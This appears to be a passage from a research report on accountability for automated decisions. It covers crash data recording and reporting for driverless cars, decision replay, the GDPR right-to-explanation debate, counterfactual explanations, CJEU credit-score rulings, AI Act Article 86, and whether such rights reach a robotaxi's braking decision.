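Section 1g of Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the keeper of a car that drives without a human driver to store 13 categories of data, including position, speed, acceleration, weather and surroundings, software status and commands sent from outside. The keeper must store this data in accidents and near-accidents, among other events. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand the data, and so can other people who need it to pursue or defend a legal claim after a crash involving the car. Molly's family could therefore ask for it directly. China also has a mandatory recorder standard, GB 44497-2024, which took effect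 in January 2026 and covers the car's motion, its surroundings and the operation of the driving system.

#### A crash that the recorder might miss

A recorder that saves data around a trigger is useless if the trigger fails, and hitting a child is just the kind of crash that might not set it off. Ordinary cars carry an event data recorder (EDR), which stores speed, braking and similar data for a few seconds around a crash. Under UN Regulation No. 160, its main trigger is a change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. If a car weighing 2,000 kilograms hits a 30-kilogram child at 40 km/h and the two briefly move together, the impact slows the car by

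40 × 30 / (2,000 + 30) ≈ 0.6 km/h

That is less than a tenth of the threshold. A deploying airbag or pop-up bonnet would also trigger the recorder, but many cars have no pop-up bonnet, and airbags rarely deploy when a car hits a pedestrian. The EU's separate entry for a "detected collision" may not help if the driving system failed to detect Molly.

Governments are aware of the weakness. A new UN group on event data recorders (EDRs) was due to hold its first meeting on November 30, 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands has proposed that the group write EDR rules for automated vehicles and explore more sensitive triggers, extra data fields and ways to protect data from fire after a crash.

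### Crash reports in the United States

The United States relies on companies to report crashes to NHTSA, its road-safety regulator. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report a crash if its driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the end of the crash. The report is due within five days of the company learning of the crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or any vehicle involved struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an automated driving system (ADS), the same deadline applies if a vehicle needed towing. Many lesser ADS crashes go into monthly reports. Failing to report truthfully can cost a company $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

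In May 2026 NHTSA counted 106 companies under the order and expected about 5,400 ADS crash reports a year. It publishes the reports every month, but companies may claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. When they do, the public file shows only a notice that the field may contain confidential business information.

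An auditor would most want the software version and the crash narrative. Outsiders need the version to tell whether five similar crashes involved the same software, and without the narrative they may know that a car hit a cyclist but have little idea how. Consumer Reports (2026) accepts that some technical details are trade secrets but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". That seems right for the sequence of events, which any witness could have described. NHTSA replies that federal law limits what it can release, and that it will keep reviewing whether it can make more public.

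Consumer Reports also objects that a company has to report only crashes it has learned about, which may give it a reason not to collect data. It cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford's cars sent it data for evaluating the system, but Ford had not designed that connection to transmit crash data. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators called.

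NHTSA responds in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that the order covers information from any source, including news reports and lawsuits. This closes one loophole but does not require a company to look for such information. The problem is probably smaller for robotaxi companies, because their cars tend to have advanced recording and data links, as NHTSA notes.

NHTSA also rejected calls for independent verification of the reports. It said verification would delay them and add to companies' burden, and that it can investigate serious cases itself. A quick, unverified report is defensible as an early warning but much weaker as evidence in a dispute. NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* warns users of the public data that reports may be incomplete or unverified.

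### One failure to brake

An invented version of Molly's crash shows how far a good record can take an investigator. A driverless car is travelling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, when she walks out from between parked cars. It brakes at 6 m/s² for the last 0.6 seconds and hits her at 27 km/h. The stored images show that she was visible for 2.5 seconds before the impact, when the car was still 26.7 metres away. Stopping from that speed at that rate takes

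11.1² / (2 × 6) = 10.3 metres

The car could have waited almost a second and a half after she appeared before braking and still stopped in time. Outsiders need only images, the car's speed and an accurate clock to establish this, and it is strong evidence that the car did not drive like a competent and careful human. The event log in the EU's 2022 text would not be precise enough on its own, because a one-second error is longer than the whole braking manoeuvre.

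Engineers could investigate further by replaying the stored sensor data through the same version of the software to see what it planned, then repeating the replay with one thing changed at a time.

| Question | What a full record shows | What it leaves open | What replay could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the ADS driving? | It had been on for four minutes; the log gives the software version | Whether the company had tested that version on similar scenes | Nothing |
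| Did it detect Molly? | The object list, if there is one, has "unknown object" at 1.5 s before impact and "pedestrian" at 0.8 s | Why recognition took so long | Whether the network recognises her sooner in a brighter coat or without the parked cars |
| Why did it brake so late? | The planned path ran straight on until 0.6 s before impact | Whether late recognition caused the late braking | Whether the car plans to brake earlier if engineers enter "pedestrian" at 1.5 s |
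| How likely was the failure? | One outcome | Whether the same scene usually ends this way | The share of 1,000 runs, with different random draws, in which the car plans to brake in time |

The first replay of a decision should use the original inputs, software and random seed unchanged, to check the record itself. If the replay produces a different plan from the one in the log, something in the record is wrong or missing, or the replay computer handles arithmetic slightly differently from the car's computer.

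Replaying a recorded drive has a technical limit. Once the replayed car brakes earlier than the real one did, the recorded images no longer show what its cameras would have seen, so engineers need a credible simulator from that point on.

Replay, like a probe, tests only what someone thinks to check. But unlike a written explanation from the car, its results don't depend on having an accurate account of how the network works. Outsiders could propose the changes and watch the company's engineers run them, so the company would not have to hand over the network's weights.

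Images recorded for human investigators may not be good enough to replay a network's decisions. Compression or a lower frame rate can change the network's output, and replaying a model with a memory also requires everything that was in its memory at the time. If a network uses 30 seconds of input, as in Tesla's example, replaying each decision from the last seven seconds before a crash would require recordings that start 37 seconds before the crash.

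### Privacy, storage and control of the data

A car that records its surroundings also records people who have nothing to do with a crash. Omeiza and colleagues point out that anyone who tracks a self-driving car can learn where its passengers go, which routes they often use, and when. The EU's 2022 text partly addresses this problem by providing a second, anonymous extract. Someone who reads the event data recorder can get the driving system's entries for the 30 seconds before the trigger, without the date, the time of day or anything that identifies the vehicle or its owner. The time of each entry is given only as how long before the trigger it occurred.

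Anonymous data of this kind suits safety research, but Molly's family needs to connect the record to a particular car and street. Access therefore has to depend on the purpose. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research company TRL, lists secure access for authorised parties and the protection of personal information among the standards a DSSAD must meet. Saving detailed data only around a trigger also limits the intrusion on privacy, because the car can discard most of its camera footage within a minute.

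That restriction also makes storage affordable. By Tesla's figures, its seven cameras would produce about 1.26 gigabytes of raw data a second at one byte per pixel. Storing all the data from an eight-hour shift would take 36 terabytes per car. The 14 seconds around a crash would take about 18 gigabytes. Replaying a network with a 30-second memory would require 44 seconds of data, or about 55 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

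The simple event log needs far less space, but old entries can disappear before anyone asks for them. The EU text recommends room for 2,500 entries, which it equates with six months of use, and lets new entries overwrite the oldest. A robotaxi that switched its system on and off for each of 20 trips a day would fill that log in about two months. A family that took three months to find a lawyer might be too late to get the entries they needed unless someone had already copied the data.

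The hardest objection to answer is that the manufacturer controls both the software that determines what counts as an event and the network needed for a replay. Tamper protection can stop someone from erasing an entry after a crash, but it cannot add a detection that the software never logged. A company could also send the regulator a digital fingerprint of the record straight after a crash, which would expose any later change but would not show whether the original was complete.

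The ITU group's design goes further towards independence. Its safety-assessment program could run on a separate computer in the car or on a remote server, and receive the driving system's picture of the road as the car drove. If an outside body ran that server, it would have its own copy before anyone knew there had been a crash. The manufacturer's software would still produce the picture, so the outside body would need a way to check it, most obviously against the raw camera images. If Molly appears in the images for 2.5 seconds but the log shows no pedestrian, a reviewer can establish that she was there without relying on the manufacturer's account.

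## The dispute over a legal right to explanation

Crash records and audits are useful mainly to people who know how to read them. Someone affected by an automated decision may just want an explanation from whoever is responsible. Since 2016, lawyers and computer scientists have disagreed about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, already gives people a right to one. Almost all the argument concerns credit scores and loans, and whether the same rules cover driving decisions is a separate question.

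### What the GDPR provides

The GDPR governs the use of personal data, which means any information about an identifiable person. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A controller that breaks the rules on automated decisions risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The dispute turns on three parts of the law:

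- **Article 22** gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A controller may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the controller relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.
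- **Articles 13 to 15** deal with information. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to notify people about the use of their data, and Article 15 lets people ask for themselves. For decisions of the kind covered by Article 22, all three require "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing for the person.
- **Recital 71** belongs to the preamble. Its list of safeguards includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they do not bind anyone.

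The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in a non-binding passage. Its binding articles give people a right to "meaningful information" and a right to contest automated decisions, but don't specify how much a company must disclose.

### A right claimed and denied

*European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) popularized the phrase "right to explanation". Two years before the GDPR took effect, Goodman and Flaxman wrote that it would "effectively create" a right for people to ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They based this on the safeguards in Article 22 and the "meaningful information" in Articles 13 and 14. They reasoned that people can explain an algorithm only if they can describe and understand the trained model. An adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate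 to the predictions, for example whether a lender's model is less likely to recommend loans to minority applicants. They expected neural networks to pose perhaps the biggest problem.

Goodman and Flaxman wanted explanations partly because algorithms can discriminate without anyone intending it. They simulated a cautious lender whose applicants were all 95% likely to repay. The lender approved a loan only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval for the applicant's chance of repaying was above 90%. When non-white applicants made up less than 30% of the population, the lender had too little data about them to be that confident, so it refused them for a reason they could hardly have guessed.

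In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi published a rebuttal in a law journal, *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*. It distinguishes explaining how a system works in general from explaining a specific decision. For a credit-scoring system, the first might include the types of data it considers and the purpose of the score, while the second might include why an applicant got a particular score and how much each item of data counted. A company can describe its system before or after it makes a decision, but it can normally explain a specific decision only afterwards.

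Wachter and colleagues looked in each part of the GDPR for a right to an explanation of a specific decision. Article 22 lists human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest the decision, but no explanation. Recital 71 mentions an explanation but is not binding. Because an earlier draft of the GDPR had contained such a right, they inferred that lawmakers had left it out on purpose. Notices under Articles 13 and 14 normally come before any decision, so they can describe only the system. A request under Article 15 can come after a decision, but the article's wording is almost the same as that of Articles 13 and 14, and courts and national laws had given the similar right in the EU's 1995 data protection directive a narrow scope. They concluded that the GDPR creates only a limited "right to be informed".

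They also pointed out that even a binding version of Recital 71 would cover few decisions. It would not apply if a person took a real part in the decision or if the effects were minor. Article 22 was also ambiguous. It could be read as a prohibition, which would require a company to have one of the permitted grounds before automating a significant decision, or only as a right to object, which would let the company carry on until somebody complained.

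Their case is strong on Article 22, where both the text and its history support it. It is weaker on Article 15, because someone who has already been refused a loan may learn nothing meaningful from a general description of the system.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who is rarely an expert, and should at least enable that person to use their other rights. For example, a loan applicant who doesn't know why the lender refused the loan can't do much with a right to contest the refusal. On this reading, Articles 13 to 15 create a right to explanation whether or not they contain the word. Custers and Heijne (2022) likewise describe the right of access as essential for exercising other data rights.

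Selbst and Powles also questioned the division between explaining the system and explaining the decision, because someone who knows exactly how a system works and what data went into it can work out what it will decide. This is true of a short scoring formula, but a person could repeat a large neural network's calculation and get the same score without understanding the reason for it, so the division is still useful for such networks.

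### Doubts about the remedy

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale focused more on what a right to an explanation would achieve than on whether it exists. The paper's subtitle calls the right "probably not the remedy you are looking for". To benefit from it, the person affected has to know that an algorithm was involved, ask for an explanation, understand it, find the fault and then complain. Most people have neither the time nor the expertise. Some faults also can't be seen in a single case. For example, a woman who is refused a loan cannot tell from her own refusal that the lender turns down women more often than men.

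Edwards and Veale preferred duties that apply before anyone complains, such as assessing a system's likely effects in advance, building privacy into its design and having outsiders certify it. The subtitle of their 2018 follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm*, suggests replacing the right to an explanation with a "right to better decisions". Regulators take a similar approach when they require a manufacturer to submit a safety case before its cars go on sale.

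This criticism shows that explanations alone are not enough, but people may still need them. A bank's impact assessment may show that its model is fair on average, even though an applicant was denied a loan because their income was mistyped. The applicant is the person most likely to notice the mistake, but only if the bank reveals which income figure it used.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and Mittelstadt, who did not object to explanations themselves, soon proposed a kind that companies could give without describing how a model works internally. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) recommends telling people what would have changed the decision. In its example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000.

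Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell want counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result next time. They would offer these explanations for every automated decision, favourable or not, including those outside Article 22. A company could provide them while revealing little about its model, and could use the same method for a simple formula or a deep network.

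#### The method as an optimisation problem

To find a counterfactual, a programmer keeps the trained model's weights fixed and adjusts the person's data instead. Suppose a model f gives a person with data x the score f(x), and the person needs the score y′. The counterfactual is the altered data x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the second penalises moving far from the person's real data. The programmer starts with a small λ and raises it until the score is close enough to the target.

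The result depends on how d measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

where the sum runs over the items of data k. MAD(k) is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between a person's value for k and the median value in the data. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if people differ widely on that item. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squaring them, also tends to produce counterfactuals in which only one or two items change, and these are easier to understand.

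#### A loan refusal in numbers

An invented lender uses only two items, income and existing debt, both in thousands of pounds:

score = 30 + income − 1.5 × debt

It approves loans at 60 points. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £10,000 scores 30 + 30 − 15 = 45, so the lender refuses. Among its customers the MAD is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debt. Three of the many changes that would raise the score to 60 are:

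| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Income rises to £45,000 | 15/10 = 1.5 |
| Income rises to £37,500 and debt falls to £5,000 | 7.5/10 + 5/4 = 2.0 |
| Debt falls to zero | 10/4 = 2.5 |

The first change has the smallest distance, and the search approaches it as λ increases. With λ at 0.01, the best answer is an income of £40,000, which scores only 55. At 0.1 it is £44,500, and at 1 it is £44,950, which scores 59.95. The lender can then tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan at an income of about £45,000.

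This is true but may not help much, because the applicant might find it easier to pay off £10,000 than to raise their income by half. The explanation also depends on the other customers. If their debts varied twice as much, with a MAD of £8,000, clearing the debt would have a distance of 1.25 and would become the explanation, even though the applicant, the formula and the refusal would be the same. Ordinary squared distance with no weighting would give another closest counterfactual, with an income of about £34,600 and debts of about £3,100.

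Wachter and colleagues accept that the closest counterfactual is not always the most useful and suggest giving people several. That would help a loan applicant, but the lender would still choose which ones to send. It could, for example, mention only income to avoid questions about how it treats debt.

#### What a counterfactual can leave out

Wachter and colleagues also tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam scores and race. For each of five students, they searched for the closest counterfactual, meaning the smallest change that would have produced an average prediction. At first the search returned meaningless values for race, such as 0.3 on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant black, so they allowed only 0 or 1. For both black students, the closest counterfactual then included being white, and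 one of them would also have needed an exam score of 33.5. This was good evidence that the network's predictions depended on race.

For the three white students, only the exam score changed, so they could not have learned from their explanations that race affected the same network's predictions. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They think large-scale statistical analysis is a better way to find systematic bias, which supports Edwards and Veale's doubts about relying on individual explanations.

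The method also treats each item of data as if it could change alone. But someone who raises their income by half has probably changed jobs, and a lender may count a new job against them. And the advice applies only to the current model, so an applicant who reaches £45,000 next year may face a new model with a higher threshold.

Counterfactual images of road scenes rest on the same idea, but an image has millions of pixels, whereas a loan application has a few entries that an applicant can recognise. A search for the smallest change to an image could therefore return a faint pattern that no one can interpret.

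### How the EU's top court changed the debate

The dispute remained largely academic for several years. Then the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, decided two cases about credit scores.

#### SCHUFA

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. An applicant who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about their score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but treated the details, including the weight of each factor, as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. If that was right, applicants had little protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, had not made a decision.

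On December 7, 2023, the Court ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, this applies when another company "draws strongly" on the score to start, carry out or end a contract with the person. The company that builds the model can therefore owe the duties of a decision-maker even if a different company refuses the loan. The Court also said that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not anyone objects, which resolved the ambiguity that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had identified.

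In SCHUFA, the Court did not rule on how much Article 15 requires a company to explain. The research programme AlgoSoc (2024) noted that SCHUFA had mainly concerned a different question, and expected the Court to answer this one in a case then pending.

#### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

That case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused to give a customer a €10-a-month contract. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR because it had neither provided meaningful information about the logic involved nor adequately explained why it could not. A second court, which had to enforce that decision, was unsure what the company had to hand over,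 so it asked the Court of Justice.

The Court answered on February 27, 2025 that a controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that people can understand which of their personal data it used, and how. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not require it.

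The Court held that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. According to the Court, the purpose of the explanation is to let the person understand and challenge the decision. The invented lender's formula is short enough for many applicants to use, but the weights of a neural network would not help an applicant contest a refusal.

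The ruling largely vindicates Selbst and Powles. It bases a right to an explanation on Article 15, which is binding, and judges the information by what people can do with it. Goodman and Flaxman were right that people could demand an explanation, although they relied mainly on other articles. Wachter and colleagues denied that this right existed, but that no longer holds for Article 15, because a company must explain how it used an individual customer's data as well as how its system works in general. Their point about scope still stands, because a company owes this explanation at least for decisions covered by Article 22, which must be solely automated and have significant effects.

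The words "actually applied" may cause difficulty for companies that use large neural networks. If a company's engineers do not know why a network produced a score, the company cannot easily describe the principles behind that score. It could describe a simpler model that imitates the network, but Rudin's objection would apply, since the simpler model may reach the same predictions in a different way. A tested counterfactual would be safer because it at least shows correctly how the real model responds to different data.

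#### Weighing trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that the logic of its assessments was a trade secret. The Court accepted that the right of access has limits, but held that a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that national law may not set a general rule denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

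The customer may still receive less than the full logic, but someone outside the company will have seen it and can check whether the explanation matches. An authority that lacks technical staff may find this hard to do with a large model, and will then still rely heavily on the company's own description.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, creates an express right to explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The Act lists these systems in an annex, and they include those used to assess creditworthiness, select job applicants and decide on public benefits. The annex also lists systems for critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes them.

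A person can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's part in the decision and of the decision's main elements. They can do so only if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in that it also covers decisions in which a person took part, such as a bank employee's decision to reject an applicant after reading an AI system's recommendation. It is narrower in that it applies only to the listed uses. It places the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system, which may know little about how the system works. Under the GDPR, however, the SCHUFA ruling had just made it easier to hold the developer of a score responsible. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not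 already provide the same right, so after Dun & Bradstreet it should matter most for decisions that are not fully automated.

In June 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, gave final approval to changes to the Act, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the changes delay some duties and simplify others for smaller organisations. The main duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring were due in August 2026 and now start in December 2027. Article 86 is not in the delayed chapter, but it depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system, so it is debatable whether people can already rely on it.

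### Proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would turn Article 22 from a right not to face automated decisions into a list of the conditions under which companies may make them. An automated decision could also count as "necessary" for a contract even if an employee could make it. At present, a regulator can argue that a lender does not need to automate its refusals if an employee could make them.

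The EU's data protection authorities replied that lawmakers should keep the prohibition in principle and clarify the exception for contracts. The Council of the EU moved in the same direction. Its first draft appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The Council's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the revised text would preserve the prohibition and its limited exceptions.

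However, the Council's drafts accepted the Commission's view of contracts. A recital in the May draft of the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) would allow a company to automate a decision even if a person could also make it. If several automated methods worked equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive one. More lenders could then automate refusals without asking for consent, but applicants would keep their rights to contest a decision and to have a person intervene.

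A less prominent change could have a greater effect on explanations. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. People who ask why a company turned them down are often preparing a complaint or a lawsuit, so a company might try to treat their requests as abuse. In *Digital Omnibus*, a statement by their joint board, the EDPB, the data protection authorities objected that a person's purpose should not be part of the definition of abuse. The Council's May draft would require the company to demonstrate an abusive intention. One of its examples is a person who offers to withdraw a request in return for some benefit.

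None of this is law. The member governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. Talks on a final text can start only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Members of the Parliament had proposed more than 1,000 amendments by October 21, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. As of December 2026, Article 22 keeps its original wording, and the Court's two rulings on credit scores apply in full.

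### Britain and California

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU but has since loosened the rules on automated decisions. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in the British version. The new articles come from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and took effect in February 2026. Companies can now automate most significant decisions without relying on a contract or explicit consent, though stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records.

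In return, a British company must give people information about a significant automated decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. These duties apply when there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision, so they would still apply if an employee approved every refusal without looking at it. British courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, but it does not bind them.

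California's privacy agency has issued rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. Businesses must give notice before using the technology and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. Those already using it have until January 1, 2027, to comply.

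People in California can also ask how the technology processed their information to produce its output about them, and how the business used that output. This amounts to a right to have a specific decision explained, which European lawyers spent nearly a decade trying to find in the GDPR. But the California rules let businesses leave out trade secrets without first showing them to a regulator or a court, which the EU requires.

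## Does a right to explanation reach a driving decision?

The GDPR covers much of the data that a self-driving car collects, but its duty to explain applies mainly to a narrow class of decisions. Researchers surveying explainable driving often assume that the GDPR already obliges self-driving cars to explain their decisions. Omeiza and colleagues reason that a car's movements reveal where its passengers go, so self-driving cars "should not be exempt from the GDPR clause on explanations". Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, cite the "right of an explanation" and conclude that cars need to comply with it. Neither group checks, when discussing the GDPR, whether braking or steering belongs to the narrow class of decisions that the duty mainly covers.

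### A robotaxi brakes too late

Suppose a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel brakes too late in an EU city and hits a pedestrian, breaking her leg. She asks the company why. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the company must give her an explanation if its car made the kind of decision Article 22 covers. The table starts with whether personal data is involved, then applies the criteria that Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* draws from the article.

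| Condition | Injured pedestrian | Injured passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Probably, because the cameras recorded her | Yes for the booking and the trip, but the car may not use this data to drive |
| A decision about the person | Disputed | Doubtful |
| Solely automated | Yes, if nobody was supervising the car | Yes, if nobody was supervising the car |
| Legal or similarly significant effects | Probably, if the injury is serious | Probably, if the injury is serious |

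The EU's Court of Justice held in 2014, in a case about a home security camera, that images of a recognisable person are personal data. *Automated Driving and Data Protection* (Funta, 2021) warns that a car's sensors can reveal a great deal about pedestrians as well as passengers. Even if the car's planner received only an anonymous moving object, the data can still be linked to the pedestrian, because the object came from the images and she can supply the time and place that connect the recording to her. The right is weakest in fatal crashes, because the GDPR does not cover a dead person's data and her family can invoke the right only if national law lets them.

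The hardest question is whether the car made a decision about her. Her best argument starts from the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes using personal data to predict someone's "behaviour, location or movements". A car does something very similar when it predicts where a pedestrian will step next, and Article 22 expressly includes profiling. In SCHUFA, the Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a credit score. Helbing describes Article 22 as protection against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision", which seems to describe someone hit by a driverless car.

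The company's best argument is that the car's decision was about its own movement, not about her. Recital 71 refers to decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, and its examples are refused credit applications and automated recruitment. The car would have treated anyone else in her position the same way. It is also hard to say when the car made the decision. A car that planned ten times a second would produce 25 trajectories in 2.5 seconds, and the fault might be that the first 20 didn't include braking. With a pure end-to-end network, the company may not know whether the system forecast her movements, and this opacity would make the legal test harder to apply.

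If a court ruled in her favour, a company could operate driverless cars only where a law authorised such decisions and included suitable safeguards. Since SCHUFA, Article 22 has been a prohibition with three exceptions. The other two require a contract or consent, and a company has neither with the people its cars pass. Countries that license driverless services could point to their traffic laws, but a court would have to decide whether the safeguards in those laws were good enough. The safeguards listed in Article 22 suit loans much better than driving, because they rely on an employee being able to reverse the decision, which is impossible after a collision.

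The other two conditions should cause less trouble. *ADM Case Law under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) reports that courts and data protection authorities have ruled many times on automated decisions since 2018, including on what "solely automated" and "similarly significant" mean. If a safety driver was at the wheel, the company could argue that a person took part in the decision, though a driver with no time to react hardly did. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities counts an effect as significant if it is prolonged or permanent.

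No court is known to have ruled on whether braking or steering can be a decision under Article 22. The company would probably win, because judges are unlikely to read a privacy law as banning driverless cars unless another law allows them. But the pedestrian has a serious textual argument based on the definition of profiling.

Even if she loses, she can use the GDPR's ordinary right of access, which doesn't depend on Article 22, to ask for the personal data the company still holds about her. The company normally has a month to answer. She might get images of herself in the road, which would help her show what the cameras recorded, but not why the car braked late.

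The company knows who the passenger is, but an empty car would have braked just as late, so her data played no part in the decision. Omeiza and colleagues' point about tracking helps her obtain her trip records, but not an explanation of the braking. Article 22 is more likely to apply to a system that stops the car when it judges that the human driver is asleep or drunk, because that system evaluates a particular person's condition and acts on the result.

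### Why the AI Act does not fill the gap

The AI Act treats driving systems as high-risk but leaves most of their regulation to vehicle law. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU laws and needs an independent assessment before sale. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives lane assistance as an example of a safety component because it could injure people by steering unexpectedly, even though a carmaker may offer it for convenience. A system that does all the driving should qualify as a safety component even more easily, and cars need type approval, which is an independent assessment.

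The effect of that classification depends on which section of Annex I lists the law governing the product. Manufacturers of Section A products, such as toys and medical devices, must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Section B covers products including aircraft, trains and vehicles. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex I* lists the two main type-approval laws for cars, Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144, in Section B.

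Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, and Article 2(2) lists them. Lawmakers changed the list in the amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* prints both versions:

| | Provisions that apply | Provisions that apply only once the sector's own law includes the high-risk requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | Articles 6(1), 102–109 and 112 | Article 57 |
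| Text now in force | Articles 6(1), 60a and 102–112 | Articles 57–59 |

Article 60a lets member states allow tests of these systems in real-world conditions. Neither version of the list includes Article 86, the right to explanation.

According to a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), vehicle law and the other sector laws will "in due course" include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, which cover matters such as risk management, training data, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements would improve the evidence available after a crash, but none of them gives an injured person a right to an explanation. Vehicle law would therefore still lack an equivalent to Article 86 even if it adopted them all.

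Article 86 also has limits. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which reproduces the text as of July 27, confirms that the right still covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those in point 2. That point lists safety components in the management and operation of "road traffic". The Commission's draft examples in AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* concern infrastructure, such as software that adjusts traffic lights or detects heavy objects on weak bridges. None is a car's own driving system, although "road traffic" might seem to include robotaxis. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that under the draft the organisation using the system must also have official status as a "critical entity".

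Persuading a court that point 2 includes robotaxis would not help a pedestrian, because Article 86 excludes every system listed there. This exclusion is strange. According to *Recital 55*, lawmakers classed these systems as high-risk because their failure could endanger lives on a large scale, yet the Act gives the people they endanger no right to an explanation.

A passenger might be able to use Article 86 in one unusual case, because Annex III also lists emotion recognition. If software judged from his face that he was angry and the company ended his ride as a result, he could argue that the right applied.

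### Decisions around driving that fit better

The right to explanation suits some decisions that companies and authorities make about riders, drivers and car owners. These decisions concern an identified person and use that person's data, and a reviewer can reverse them.

Suppose a robotaxi company's software closes a rider's account after cabin cameras record damage on three trips. The company can tell her which trips counted and whether two would have been enough to close the account, and she can reply that another passenger caused the damage. Whether the closure significantly affects her depends on her circumstances. A blind rider with no other way to get to work has a better case than a rider who owns a car.

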